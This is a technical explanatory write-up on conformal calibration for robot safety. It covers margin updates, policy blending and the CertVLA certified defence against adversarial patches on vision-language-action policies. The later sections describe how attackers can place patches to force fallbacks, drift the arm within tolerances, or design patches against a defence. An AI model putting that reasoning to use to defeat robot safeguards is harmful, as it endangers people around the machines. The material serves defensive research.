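Suppose κ = 0.3 and the current margin is 2.0. If the new threshold is 1.35, the margin drops only to 1.5, because the change of 0.5 could raise a score by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and 1.35 + 0.15 = 1.5. If the new threshold is 2.35, the margin has to rise to 2.5 for the same reason. With the same threshold and κ = 0.9, it would have to rise to 5.5.

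Once κ reaches 1, the rule can lower a margin but not raise it, because each extra unit of margin might add a whole unit of error. Near x = 0 in the counterexample, one more unit of margin means one more unit of input and two more units of error, so κ is at least 2. If the threshold came out above the current margin, there would be no admissible update, and the engineer would learn before deploying the controller that the method doesn't work with this model.

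When an update exists, the method guarantees, with confidence 1−δ over the calibration runs, that at least a fraction 1−α of runs with the new controller keep their model error within r′. Those runs stay in the safe set for the whole time horizon if they start there. This guarantee holds before the new controller has been run. An engineer who can tolerate some unsafe runs can more simply freeze the new controller, record fresh runs with it and count the failures, which gives a valid bound on the failure rate without κ.

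The confidence also applies to only one update at a time. To have the same confidence in all the margins of 20 updates together, an engineer would have to apply the union bound and divide δ by 20.

### What the repair assumes

The difficult part is finding κ. It is the product of two sensitivities: how much the input changes per unit of margin, and how much the score changes per unit of input. For runs of length T, the second has the form

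a + b(e^(ΛT) − 1).

Here a measures how strongly the model error depends directly on the input. The other term arises because a different input leads to different states, where the model may be less accurate. The constant Λ bounds how fast two runs can drift apart. If Λ is 1 per second, the factor in brackets is about 147 for a 5-second run and about 22,000 for a 10-second run. Proving that κ is below 1 therefore requires short runs, a very accurate model or a controller that hardly reacts to its margin.

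These sensitivities also depend on the true system, so the engineer must know how quickly f can change with the state and the input. Ordinary conformal calibration needs no information about the system. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the second sensitivity from data when the formula is too pessimistic, which adds some failure probability.

All runs must also stay in a bounded region for every margin under consideration, and the controller's input must vary smoothly with both the state and the margin. Only the starting state may be random. Some input must always satisfy the constraint, which becomes harder as the margin grows because motors have limited power.

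Over repeated rounds, the margin can settle near a fixed point r*, where it equals the 1−α quantile of the scores that its own controller produces. There is at most one such point if κ is below 1, but the proof of convergence needs κ below 1/3. Each round then multiplies the distance from r* by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is 6/7 for κ = 0.3, and adds a term for the error in estimating the quantile. If that error never exceeds C, the margin ends up within C/(1 − 3κ) of r*, or 10C for κ = 0.3. Converging to r* itself requires increasing the number of calibration runs from round to round. The safety guarantee for each round doesn't depend on convergence, so an engineer can stop at any time.

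### Pendulum, maze and drone

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method in three simulations, each with a 90 percent coverage target. The first was the pendulum from Hsu and Tsukamoto's study, with a cruder model. In the second, a point-shaped robot crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles, and the model was least accurate near the obstacles. They compared the full method with a controller that had no margin, one that calibrated its margin once and kept it, and one that recalibrated every round without adding anything for the update. The table gives the last round's results.

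| Method | Pendulum: margin | Coverage | Stable runs | Maze: margin | Coverage | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0% | 36% | 0 | – | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 0.5271 | 98% | 100% | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated only | 0.5272 | 99% | 100% | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Full method | 0.5282 | 100% | 100% | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

The circular dependence made practically no difference for the pendulum, but in the maze a single calibration led to coverage of only 66.8 percent. Every run with a margin was still safe, whichever method had set the margin. The margin allows for an error that pushes the robot straight towards an obstacle, so a larger error in another direction may do no harm. The maze is therefore evidence that coverage can fall well short of its target, while the constructed example with the backwards model is evidence that safety can fail too.

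The full method overshot its target by almost ten points, partly because of the confidence correction. With 200 calibration runs, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the corrected rule takes the 198th smallest score, whereas the ordinary conformal rule would take the 181st. But the full method's margin was only 6 percent higher than the one calibrated once, which means many of the scores must lie close together.

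The third simulation was of a drone that had to fly through a corridor of columns. A larger margin made the model error worse, because the drone kept braking abruptly when the constraint blocked its way, and the model left out the damping that matters in such manoeuvres. With the initial margin of 2, the drone tried to fly around the whole course. With the margin of 0.671 from a single calibration, it entered the course and got stuck. Repeated updates reached a margin at which it flew through consistently and kept the required distance from the columns. The excessive margin reduced performance but not safety. In the maze, a larger margin tended to reduce the model error, because it kept the robot away from the places where the model is worst. So an engineer can't tell in general whether a larger margin will raise or lower the scores.

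None of these simulations strictly tests the theorem. They used κ values of 0.8 for the pendulum, 0.3 for the maze and 0.6 for the drone. These values were chosen rather than calculated from the systems' properties, and only the maze value is low enough for the convergence proof to apply. The drone simulator also varied thrust randomly, which the theory excludes. The results do show that the update rule can work well with a plausible κ.

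### A pedestrian who reacts

The update rule comes from earlier work on a different circular problem. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a self-driving car near a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path, and a run's score is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions. The calibrated threshold is the radius of a tube around the predicted path, and the car's plan must stay outside that tube. But the pedestrian reacts to the car. A smaller radius lets the car pass closer, which makes the pedestrian step further aside and the prediction less accurate.

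The rounds are the same as before, but κ now measures how much a change of radius can alter the pedestrian's path by changing the car's plan. This requires a limit on how strongly the pedestrian reacts, which is harder to justify for a person than for a pendulum. The car's whole sequence of inputs is also fixed in advance, whereas a barrier controller responds to the current state. The first radius must already be safe, such as a generous 2 metres. The 2026 version doesn't require a safe first radius, but its guarantee starts only with the first update.

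In the simulation, the pedestrian walked at a steady pace and moved away from the car when it came near, which the predictor didn't account for. With 1,000 runs per round, the radius and the cost of the car's plan settled after a few rounds, and coverage stayed at its target throughout. But κ was sometimes 1 or more, and the theory requires it to be below 1. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore estimated κ by making small changes to the car's plan and treated it as a setting to tune, so the simulation supports the rule as a heuristic. An earlier method for robots in crowds, by Huang and colleagues, also updated its plans in rounds, but it guaranteed safety only after convergence, which may never happen.

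*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the approach to several machines that choose their actions jointly. It too compares the scores before and after an update under the same random conditions.

### Limiting the departure from a safe policy

All of these methods require knowing how the world will respond to a new controller. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using policies that choose their actions at random, with known probabilities. If the world responds to a given action the same way whichever policy chose it, changing the policy changes only the frequencies of the actions, which the engineer can compute exactly.

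Conformal policy control blends a safe policy with a newly trained one. Each action gets a weight equal to the smaller of its probability under the new policy and β times its probability under the safe policy, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a robot arm's safe policy picks up glasses with a familiar grip 90 percent of the time and a faster grip 10 percent of the time, while the new policy uses the faster grip 80 percent of the time. With β = 2, both grips have a weight of 0.2, so the arm uses each half the time. With β = 4, it uses the faster grip two thirds of the time. The blend matches the safe policy when β is very small and the new policy when β is large.

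The recorded runs of the safe policy are enough to estimate the risk of any such blend. At β = 2, the faster grip is five times as common as in the recordings, so each glass dropped with that grip counts as five drops, while each glass dropped with the familiar grip counts as five ninths of a drop. The estimate also includes one imaginary observation with the worst possible loss, which stands for the unknown next action, much as an infinite score does in ordinary calibration.

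The engineer starts from the smallest β and raises it until the estimated risk first exceeds α, then keeps the last acceptable value. Prinster and colleagues explain that the search has to run in this direction because estimating the risk of every blend and picking the largest β that looked safe would favour blends whose estimated risk happened to be too low.

Even so, the guarantee is not exactly α. For a loss between 0 and B, the average loss is at most

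α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration example were replaced. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 6.9 percent. If the policy changes several times, the exact weights are also too expensive to compute, and the experiments used approximations.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem designed to resemble the engineering of biological molecules. Without any control, more than 80 percent of its proposals soon broke the problem's constraints. Limiting that rate to somewhat above 60 percent produced slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another experiment, an algorithm chose which examples to learn from in each of three data sets. The method kept the rate of forbidden choices at its target of 20 percent while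 the prediction error fell.

Conformal policy control can't repair a barrier controller directly. Such a controller picks a single input in each state, and with a new margin it may pick one that the old controller never used. The recordings then contain no examples to reweight. Long episodes are a problem even for random policies, because the ratios of the action probabilities multiply over the episode. If each of 50 actions is 1.1 times as likely under the new policy, the episode gets a weight of about 117, and a few such episodes can dominate the risk estimate.

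## The max-min-max episode score for robot actions, August 2026

CertVLA (Lu et al., August 2026) combines covering masks with a calibrated acceptance threshold in one robot controller. The masks ensure that the model receives some images without the attacker's pixels, and the threshold sets how closely two movements must agree.

### Scaling the disagreement between movements

At each policy query, the controller puts one mask, i, on the camera images and gets an action chunk, Aᵢ, from the model. This chunk is called an anchor, and the arm may carry it out if it passes a series of checks. For each check, the controller keeps the first mask, adds a second, j, and gets another chunk, Aᵢⱼ. The distance d(Aᵢ, Aᵢⱼ) measures how much the second mask changed the movement.

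The distance d compares two whole chunks. With eight steps of seven numbers each, that gives 56 differences, and what a given tolerance permits depends on how d combines them into one number. If d were a plain average, a tolerance of 0.04 would allow a single number to change by 2.24. A gripper command that runs from −1 to 1 can change by at most 2, so the gripper could open for one step and the chunk would still count as consistent.

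Raw distances are not comparable between pairs of masks. Even without an attack, a second mask over an empty corner of the bench hardly changes the movement, while one over the mug may change it a lot. If all raw distances shared a single tolerance, the pairs that hide the mug would determine it, and a patch in the empty corner could change the movement by far more than the ordinary variation there without exceeding the tolerance. Forecasts that get worse with time had the same problem, and the solution is again to divide by a typical value.

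Lu and colleagues estimate a scale Qᵢⱼ for each ordered pair of masks. It is the β-quantile of that pair's distances in a set of clean runs, with β = 0.95 in their main experiments. The normalised distance is

zᵢⱼ = d(Aᵢ, Aᵢⱼ) / (Qᵢⱼ + ε).

The constant ε is 10⁻⁸ and prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means the second mask changed the movement about as much as it does at the 95th percentile of clean queries.

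The order of the masks matters even though both orders produce the same image. Suppose mask 1 hides the mug and mask 2 hides an empty part of the bench. The chunk A₁ comes from an image with the mug hidden, and adding mask 2 hardly changes it. The chunk A₂ comes from an image that shows the mug, and adding mask 1 may change it a lot. Both comparisons use the chunk A₁₂ but start from different anchors, so Q₁₂ is small and Q₂₁ may be large.

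### From distances to one score

Write zₜᵢⱼ for the normalised distance at query t. The score of a run is

S = maxₜ minᵢ maxⱼ zₜᵢⱼ,

where the outer maximum is over the run's queries, the minimum over first masks and the inner maximum over second masks. Two chunks agree at threshold τ if their normalised distance is at most τ. The claim is that S ≤ τ exactly when every query has a first mask whose chunk agrees with the chunks under all the second masks.

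The proof applies the rules for turning requirements into scores, one operation at a time. S ≤ τ means that minᵢ maxⱼ zₜᵢⱼ ≤ τ at every query t, so at every query some first mask i has maxⱼ zₜᵢⱼ ≤ τ. For that mask, zₜᵢⱼ ≤ τ for every second mask j, which is the definition of agreement with all of them. Each step is reversible, so the two conditions are equivalent.

Here is a run with two masks and two queries. Each row contains the comparisons for one anchor.

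| Query | First mask | Second mask 1 | Second mask 2 | Row maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

At query 1, the better anchor is under mask 2, with a row maximum of 1.1. At query 2, it is under mask 1, with a row maximum of 0.8. The score is the larger of these, so S = 1.1. (The policy in this example starts each answer from random noise, which is why a mask compared with itself gives 0.6 or 0.7 rather than zero.)

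Swapping the minimum and the inner maximum would give a weaker test. At a threshold of 0.75, query 2 would pass because the anchor under mask 1 agrees with the chunk under second mask 1, and the anchor under mask 2 agrees with the chunk under second mask 2. But no single anchor agrees with both chunks. The arm can carry out only one chunk, and it is unknown which second mask hides the patch, so the controller needs an anchor that agrees with the chunks under all of them.

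### Setting the threshold on separate runs

Lu and colleagues use one set of clean runs to estimate the scales and then freeze them. A second set gives the episode scores, and τ is the k-th smallest of these n scores, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as before. Suppose nine calibration runs have the scores

0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.6.

At α = 0.1, k is 9 and τ is 2.6. At α = 0.5, k is 5 and τ is 1.2. The example run, with a score of 1.1, passes at either threshold.

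The clean-coverage lemma follows from the rank argument. If the calibration runs and a new clean run are exchangeable, the new run scores at most τ with probability at least 1−α. By the equivalence above, every query in the new run has an anchor that passes with the same probability.

The scales need their own data because they are part of the score, as the weights on forecast errors were. Suppose an engineer used the same nine runs to set the scales and calibrate τ, with β = 1. Each scale would be the largest distance for its pair across the nine runs, so neither the calibration scores nor τ could exceed 1. New runs would have no part in setting the scales, so nothing would limit how often their scores exceeded 1.

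The scales Qᵢⱼ don't need to be accurate, because the lemma holds for any positive numbers chosen in advance. Successive queries in a run resemble each other, so Qᵢⱼ may be a poor estimate of the 95th percentile for future runs, but this only makes the certificate looser than necessary for some pairs of masks.

For a given pair, the tolerance on the raw distance is τ(Qᵢⱼ + ε). With Qᵢⱼ = 0.05, the tolerance is 0.06 at α = 0.5 and 0.13 at α = 0.1. Raising β raises the scales, but on the same recorded runs it also lowers the scores and therefore τ, so the tolerance can rise or fall. Lu and colleagues found the effect of β was not monotonic. They chose β = 0.95 to limit the influence of extreme distances without making τ very large.

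All the main experiments use α = 0.5. The lemma then guarantees only that half of clean runs pass on average, with a threshold near the median clean score. Getting 95 percent of clean runs to pass requires a higher threshold. A small calibration set also leaves the true coverage very uncertain. With nine independent calibration runs and no ties, coverage follows a Beta(5, 5) distribution and falls between 21 and 79 percent for 95 percent of calibration sets.

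### Choosing an anchor during a run

At each query, the recovery algorithm looks for an anchor whose whole row is within τ:

1. The controller puts a first mask on the images and obtains the anchor.
2. It adds the second masks one at a time and computes the normalised distances. If any of them is above τ, it can abandon this anchor at once and try the next.
3. If the whole row is within τ, it can stop searching. The arm carries out the anchor, and the query counts as certified.
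4. If no anchor passes, the arm carries out a fallback action, and the query counts as uncertified.

The two-mask chunks serve only as checks. The arm carries out a chunk from a single-mask image, which shows the model more of the scene.

Early stopping can avoid many model calls. On images 224 pixels wide, 75-pixel masks with a stride of 38 cover patches of up to 38 pixels. They need five positions along each axis, or 25 masks in total. For a policy that always gives the same answer to the same image, a full search takes 325 calls, 25 for the one-mask images and 300 for the different two-mask images. If the first anchor passes, 25 calls are enough, one for the anchor and 24 for the second masks.

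Calibration can't stop at the first anchor that passes, because it needs the exact score and τ hasn't been set yet. It can still skip some comparisons. In the example, query 1 has already contributed 1.1 to the outer maximum when the program reaches query 2. The first row for query 2 has a maximum of 0.8, so the minimum for query 2 is at most 0.8 and cannot affect the score, and the program can skip the other row.

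Early stopping also causes a problem for the clean-coverage lemma. At τ = 1.2, the controller rejects the anchor under mask 1 at query 1, because 1.4 exceeds the threshold, and carries out the one under mask 2. At τ = 2.6, it accepts the anchor under mask 1. The arm then moves differently, so the cameras record different images at query 2 and the table's numbers for that query no longer apply. The threshold has therefore changed a run in which every query passes. Error margins have the same circular dependence, and an acceptance threshold avoids it only if the controller ignores the threshold until a query fails.

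A controller that always carries out the anchor with the smallest row maximum doesn't use the threshold τ until it has found that anchor. Its scores are comparable to the calibration scores if the calibration runs used the same rule, but it has to search all the anchors, although it can abandon some rows early. If the controller stops the search early, exchangeability requires the additional assumption that the choice of anchor matters little. The update rule by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues doesn't directly fix this, because it requires the score to change gradually with the threshold, and a tiny change in τ can switch the arm to a different anchor. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that exchangeability failed by a measurable amount for a robot controller that queries its model more often when its score is high.

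After a fallback, the arm keeps working and may still complete the task, but the run loses its certificate, even if every later query passes. This is because a patch that controls the arm through a few fallback actions may leave it in a position from which it can't complete the task, even if its later actions are good. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked a policy in simulation with a patch that covered 5 percent of the image, then removed the patch and let the policy continue with clean images. On a set of long tasks, after the attack had affected five more action chunks, or two seconds of movement, only 36.2 percent of runs could still succeed.

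### Why a certified action is close to an attack-free one

The attack-erasure theorem applies to a single query. If the patch is small enough for at least one mask to hide it, and the controller has accepted the anchor Aᵢ, then the model's output for the clean scene under some pair of masks is within the tolerance of Aᵢ. The clean scene is the same camera view without the patch.

The proof has three steps:

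1. Some mask in the set, say j*, hides the patch completely.
2. Under masks i and j*, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same two masks. The instruction and the joint readings are also the same, so the model gives the same answer to both. If the policy uses random noise, the comparison assumes the same noise.
3. The controller accepted Aᵢ only after comparing it with the chunk under every second mask. One of these was j*, so d(Aᵢ, Aᵢⱼ*) ≤ τ(Qᵢⱼ* + ε).

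The third step directly compares the chunk that the arm carries out with the attack-free one. The proof therefore doesn't rely on two movements being close because both are close to a third, which doesn't follow when "close" means within a tolerance.

The patch may still be visible in the image that produced the accepted anchor, because the theorem doesn't require mask i to hide it. The attacker can then influence the arm's movement, but only within a tolerance that depends on where the patch lies. Suppose the scales in the anchor's row are 0.05 for most second masks and 0.4 for the one that hides the mug. At τ = 1.2, the tolerances are 0.06 and 0.48. An attacker gets the wider tolerance by putting the patch where only the mask that hides the mug also hides the patch. Since the patch's location is unknown, the controller can rely only on the larger bound, τ(Qᵢᵐᵃˣ + ε), where Qᵢᵐᵃˣ is the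 largest scale in the row.

None of the three steps uses the calibration data, so the theorem holds for any value of τ, even one calibrated on too few runs or on runs that were not exchangeable with the present one. At τ = 0, the theorem guarantees that the arm does exactly what the model would do for an attack-free image, but almost no query passes. Calibration determines only how often clean runs pass and how wide the tolerance is.

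The clean-coverage lemma holds even if the masks don't hide the patch. If the masks were two small squares in the corners of the image, calibration would still produce a threshold that clean runs meet with the chosen probability, but the test would not protect against a patch in the middle of the image. An evaluator couldn't detect this from the coverage figure, so they have to check the size condition on the masks separately.

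That condition concerns the patch's size in pixels, which depends on its distance from the camera. In a 224-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a card 5 centimetres wide spans 38 pixels at a distance of about 26 centimetres, and more if the camera comes closer. A wrist camera can easily get that close when the arm reaches for a mug beside the card. If the patch becomes larger than the masks, step 1 of the proof fails, but the test may still pass. The same is true if a bright card makes the camera adjust its exposure, because this changes pixels far from the card.

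The proof does not depend on what the patch contains or how the attacker made it. The theorem therefore also covers an adversarial pattern on the surface of an object, if the visible part of the pattern fits under a mask. But if the pattern is on the mug, any mask that hides the pattern also hides much of the mug. The attack-free answer is then the model's answer to a scene with its most important object mostly hidden.

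### Why one mask is not enough

A simpler test would compare each anchor only with the other anchors. It would also have an erasure theorem, since one of the anchors comes from an image without the patch. But if only one mask hides the patch, the patch is still visible in the images that produce all the other anchors. The attacker can make these anchors differ from the attack-free one, so that no anchor agrees with all the others. The test would detect the attack but leave the arm with no certified action.

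With pairs of masks, one anchor's first mask hides the patch. Every image in that anchor's row includes this mask, so every distance in the row is the same as it would be without the patch. If the row is within τ on the clean scene, it stays within τ under attack, and the controller has a certified action.

This also allows CertVLA to issue a certificate for an image that may already contain a patch. Xiang and colleagues certify only labelled clean images. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that their certificate can't be used in deployment simply by requiring the label under every pair of masks to match the label on the unmasked image. Suppose a clean image meets this requirement and an attacker then adds a patch that changes its unmasked label. The masks that hide the patch restore the original label, which no longer matches the unmasked one, so the attacked image can never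 be certified. CertVLA avoids this problem by never using the unmasked answer as the reference.

MRCert gives a stronger guarantee than CertVLA, but for image labels instead of robot actions. It proves that the label it returns for a possibly attacked image is the one it would have returned for the clean image. For an attacked image, this requires a mask under which the label stays the same for every combination of three further masks. On ImageNet, with patches 16 pixels wide, Zhou and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 35.1 percent on attacked images, where the best earlier method had failed completely. CertVLA needs only one further mask at a time because its guarantee is weaker. It guarantees that the arm's movement is close to the model's output for a clean scene with two masks on it, and that output may differ from the model's output for the unmasked scene.

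### From one query to a whole run

A run is certified if all its queries are certified. Applying the erasure theorem to each query shows that every chunk the arm carried out in a certified run was within the tolerance of an attack-free answer. The theorem holds for every permitted patch at every query, so this guarantee holds even if the attacker watches the arm and changes the patch's content and position between queries in response.

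This guarantee doesn't require adding up probabilities over the queries, so it is just as strong for a run of 500 queries as for a run of five. Longer runs are less likely to pass because S is a maximum over more queries. Calibration accounts for this automatically if the calibration runs have the same distribution of lengths as future runs and end by the same rule. In the evaluation by Lu and colleagues, a run ends as soon as the task succeeds. If the calibration runs had continued after that point, the extra queries could have raised their scores.

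Each comparison uses the state the arm has actually reached. A patch that shifts every chunk by 2 millimetres in the same direction could therefore, in principle, move the arm 10 centimetres off course in 50 chunks without any query failing. The policy would usually detect and correct this drift, but the certificate doesn't establish that it will.

### The condition for task success

Lu and colleagues add a condition, dual-mask rollout correctness, to extend the guarantee from consistent actions to task completion. For a given task, policy and environment, it requires that a defended run succeed whenever each chunk is within the tolerance of some clean two-mask answer at the state reached. When the condition holds, a certified run always completes its task, whatever permitted patches the attacker uses.

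Rollout correctness is modelled on two-mask correctness but is much harder to check. For a labelled image, a program can determine whether two-mask correctness holds by trying every pair of masks. Rollout correctness covers every sequence of movements that stays within the tolerances. There are infinitely many such sequences, so testing cannot prove rollout correctness, although a single certified run that fails its task would disprove it.

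Whether the condition holds also depends on the threshold τ. Raising τ lets more runs meet the tolerance, and all of them have to succeed, so a condition that holds at one threshold holds at every lower one but may fail at a higher one. At a very high threshold, the condition is false for any real task, because it would require the arm to complete the task however it moved. A smaller α raises τ, so more clean runs pass, but it becomes less plausible that a certified run will succeed. For the nine calibration scores above, reducing α from 0.5 to 0.1 more than doubles every tolerance.

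Tests with random disturbances could be misleading here. Wu and colleagues compared their attacked runs with runs in which they added random errors of the same average size to the actions. After five chunks, 89.9 percent of the runs with random errors could still succeed, compared with 36.2 percent of the attacked runs. When the random errors kept a constant direction, the figure was 87.0 percent. So a policy that tolerates random errors of a given size may not tolerate an attacker's errors of the same size. Wu and colleagues did not restrict their patch to any tolerance, so its errors may have been larger than CertVLA would accept. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt rollout correctness when the only evidence for it comes from random tests.

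### How an attacker can force a rejection

A run that passes without an attack may fail with one. The score takes a minimum over first masks, so a clean query passes if even one row is within τ. An attacker can place the patch where it spoils that row, leaving only rows that fail anyway.

In query 1 of the example, only the row for mask 2 passes at τ = 1.2. Suppose the attacker puts the patch where mask 1 hides it and mask 2 doesn't. The attack doesn't affect the row for mask 1, which still contains 0.6 and 1.4 and fails because 1.4 exceeds τ. In the row for mask 2, the anchor comes from an image that shows the patch, but the chunk under both masks comes from an image that hides it. If the attacker can push the anchor more than the tolerance away from that chunk, this row fails too, and the controller has to use its fallback. A patch that only mask 2 hides couldn't force the fallback, because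 the row for mask 2 would still pass.

At τ = 2.6, all four rows in the table pass on the clean images. Some mask hides the patch wherever it is, and that mask's row passes, so no permitted patch could force a rejection at either query. For a single query, this is the counterpart of two-mask correctness. The result doesn't extend to the whole run, because the attacker may influence the arm's movement at query 1 within the tolerance. The arm would then be in a different position at query 2, and some rows may be above 2.6 there even without a patch.

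An engineer could calibrate a stricter score that replaces the minimum over first masks with a maximum. For the example run, this score is 2.0 instead of 1.1. A clean run that passes the stricter test has no query at which a patch could have forced a rejection from the same position. However, the stricter score requires a higher threshold for the same α, and therefore wider tolerances.

Unlike PatchCleanser, CertVLA needs a fallback for queries where no anchor passes. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) point out in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that an attacker can trigger such a fallback deliberately, and the system then depends on how good the fallback is.

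## Certified success in simulation and on a real robot

Lu and colleagues tested CertVLA mainly in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. Its four suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each, and the Long tasks have several stages. The tests used four policies: OpenVLA, its successor OpenVLA-OFT, and π0 and π0.5, which build each action chunk from random noise. OpenVLA had extra training on images with two masks.

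A run counts as a defended success if the arm completes the task with CertVLA running, and as a certified success if every query also passes the consistency test. The table gives percentages averaged over the four suites.

| Policy | Patch: defended | Patch: certified | Texture: defended | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned | 94 | 82.5 | 70.25 | 56.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94 | 94 | 78 | 76.75 |
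| π0 | 83.5 | 61.75 | 84 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.75 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

Under patch attacks, every successful OpenVLA-OFT run was also certified. About a quarter of π0's successful runs were not, because at least one query had no passing anchor and the arm carried out a fallback. The fallback is the anchor with the smallest disagreement found before the search stopped. No theorem covers fallbacks, but they often work. On the Spatial suite, π0 succeeded in 82 percent of runs but had certified success in only 36 percent, so most of its successes there included a fallback.

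The certified column excludes runs that passed at every query but failed the task. Any such run would disprove rollout correctness, but Lu and colleagues count these runs together with all other failures, so the results give no direct evidence on whether it holds.

The weakest results are for textures on the Long suite. Fine-tuned OpenVLA completed 37 percent of these runs and OpenVLA-OFT 40 percent, and their certified success rates were 30 and 37 percent. Under patch attacks, the same policies completed 88 and 86 percent of Long runs, so masking alone doesn't explain the failures. A more likely reason is that any mask that hides the texture also hides an object the task requires. π0 and π0.5 completed 74 and 90 percent of Long runs under the texture attack, perhaps because hidden objects affect them less.

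### How strong the attacks were

The simulation results don't include success rates without an attack or without the defence, so those have to come from other studies. *Tex3D* (2026), which introduced the texture attack, tested the same four policies on the same suites. Their average success was between 76 and 97 percent without an attack and between 12 and 31 percent with one. CertVLA's 70 to 94.5 percent is much better, if the attacks were equally strong. They may not have been, because the proof requires the visible texture to fit under a mask in each camera view. Lu and colleagues state this requirement but don't say how they enforced it when the wrist camera came close to an object.

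For patches, the comparison depends heavily on the policy. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), one of the two patch attacks that Lu and colleagues cite, designed its patches on OpenVLA and transferred them to other policies. Patches designed with simulated recordings reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97 to 43.5 percent, and those designed with real recordings reduced it to 61.5 percent. But π0 without a defence still succeeded in 86 and 83.5 percent of runs, respectively, compared with 92 percent without an attack. If Lu and colleagues used these patches on π0, its 83.5 percent success with the defence was no improvement.

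Other patches do much more damage to π0. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used patches that reduced its success from 93.8 to 49.6 percent on the Goal suite and from 81 to 32.8 percent on Long. CertVLA's 86 and 74 percent on these suites would be a large gain against an attack of that strength.

The standard patch in *When Robots Obey the Patch* is 50 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, which exceeds the 38-pixel limit that Lu and colleagues use in one of their mask comparisons. With a patch close to that limit, about 39 pixels wide or 3 percent of the image, undefended OpenVLA-OFT still had 79.75 percent success. A patch small enough for the certificate to cover may therefore do less damage, leaving less for the defence to repair.

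Lu and colleagues don't describe testing patches designed against CertVLA. Their proof covers such patches, but success rates against them might be lower than those measured. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence based on adversarial training, which trains a policy on attacked images. On the Long suite, OpenVLA-OFT with this defence succeeded in 85.2 percent of runs against a patch designed for the original policy, but in only 43.8 percent against one designed for the defended policy. An attacker targeting CertVLA could design a patch to force rejections, which could reduce both defended and certified success.

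### What α = 0.5 means

The main experiments use α = 0.5, so the coverage lemma guarantees only that at least half of clean runs pass on average. A smaller α would raise the guaranteed fraction but widen the tolerances.

CertVLA's distance averages the changes across all the numbers in the executed actions, with each change measured as a fraction of the largest possible one. If the arm carries out eight steps of seven numbers, fully reversing the gripper command for one step adds only 1/56, or about 0.018. In the earlier example with nine calibration runs, one pair of masks had a tolerance of 0.06 at α = 0.5 and 0.13 at α = 0.1. If nothing else changed, the first tolerance would allow a reversed gripper command in three of the eight steps, and the second in seven. A small α can therefore make the certificate too weak to be useful for picking up a mug.

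However, the certified success rates are surprisingly high for α = 0.5. If the calibration scores are all different and the new run is exchangeable with them, average coverage is k/(n+1). This is at most 67 percent, for two calibration runs, and approaches 50 percent as n grows. Yet OpenVLA-OFT had certified success in 94 percent of runs under patch attack, and 27 of the 32 combinations of policy, suite and attack had certified success above 50 percent. Certified success also requires completing the task, so the pass rates must have been at least as high, even though an attack would normally be expected to lower them.

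The calibration runs may have been longer or harder than the test runs, which would make the threshold higher than it would be if the two sets were exchangeable. Many tied scores could also explain the high rates, as could a calibration set so small that the threshold was far above the median by chance. A difference between policies would not explain them if each policy had its own calibration, because a noisy policy would get wider tolerances and about half of its clean runs would still pass.

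To choose between these explanations, a reader needs to know the number of calibration runs and the share of new clean runs that passed. The paper gives neither, and the supplement it cites for further details is not attached. All the runs in the paper's main table were under attack, so the table doesn't test the coverage lemma.

### Smaller masks and larger patches

Lu and colleagues also varied the number of masks while keeping the certified patch size fixed at 38 pixels. Using more masks allowed each one to be smaller, which substantially increased OpenVLA-OFT's defended success. π0's defended success stayed high throughout, and certified success rose for both. Using more masks also requires more model calls. The figures below come from the covering condition for a 224-pixel image, with the smallest masks that satisfy it. The last column assumes a policy that always returns the same output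 for the same image.

| Number of masks | Mask width | Image area under one mask | Calls for a full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 pixels | 20% | 45 |
| 25 | 75 pixels | 11% | 325 |
| 64 | 61 pixels | 7% | 2,080 |

With 75-pixel masks, certifying larger patches reduced both defended and certified success. Larger patches require the masks to overlap more, so a 50-pixel patch needs 49 masks instead of 25, and each anchor has to agree with 49 chunks to pass. With the number of masks fixed at 64, larger masks also reduced both rates, especially for OpenVLA-OFT, because each mask hid more of the scene.

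Reducing α made both policies pass more often, but only by widening the tolerances.

### Ten trials on a real arm

For the real-robot test, Lu and colleagues used π0.5 to control one arm of a two-armed Piper robot in a pick-and-place task, with one camera facing the scene and another on the wrist. They report ten trials. The exact 95 percent binomial intervals below were calculated from their percentages, assuming ten independent trials per condition.

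| Condition | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No patch, success | 90% | 56–100% |
| Patch without defence, success | 40% | 12–74% |
| Patch with CertVLA, success | 60% | 26–88% |
| Patch with CertVLA, certified success | 30% | 7–65% |

The improvement from 40 to 60 percent is two extra successes. If the defence made no difference and ten of the twenty attacked trials succeeded, the defended arm would get six or more of them by chance about 33 percent of the time. The evidence that the patch does harm is stronger, because a split at least as uneven as nine successes without the patch and four with it would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time.

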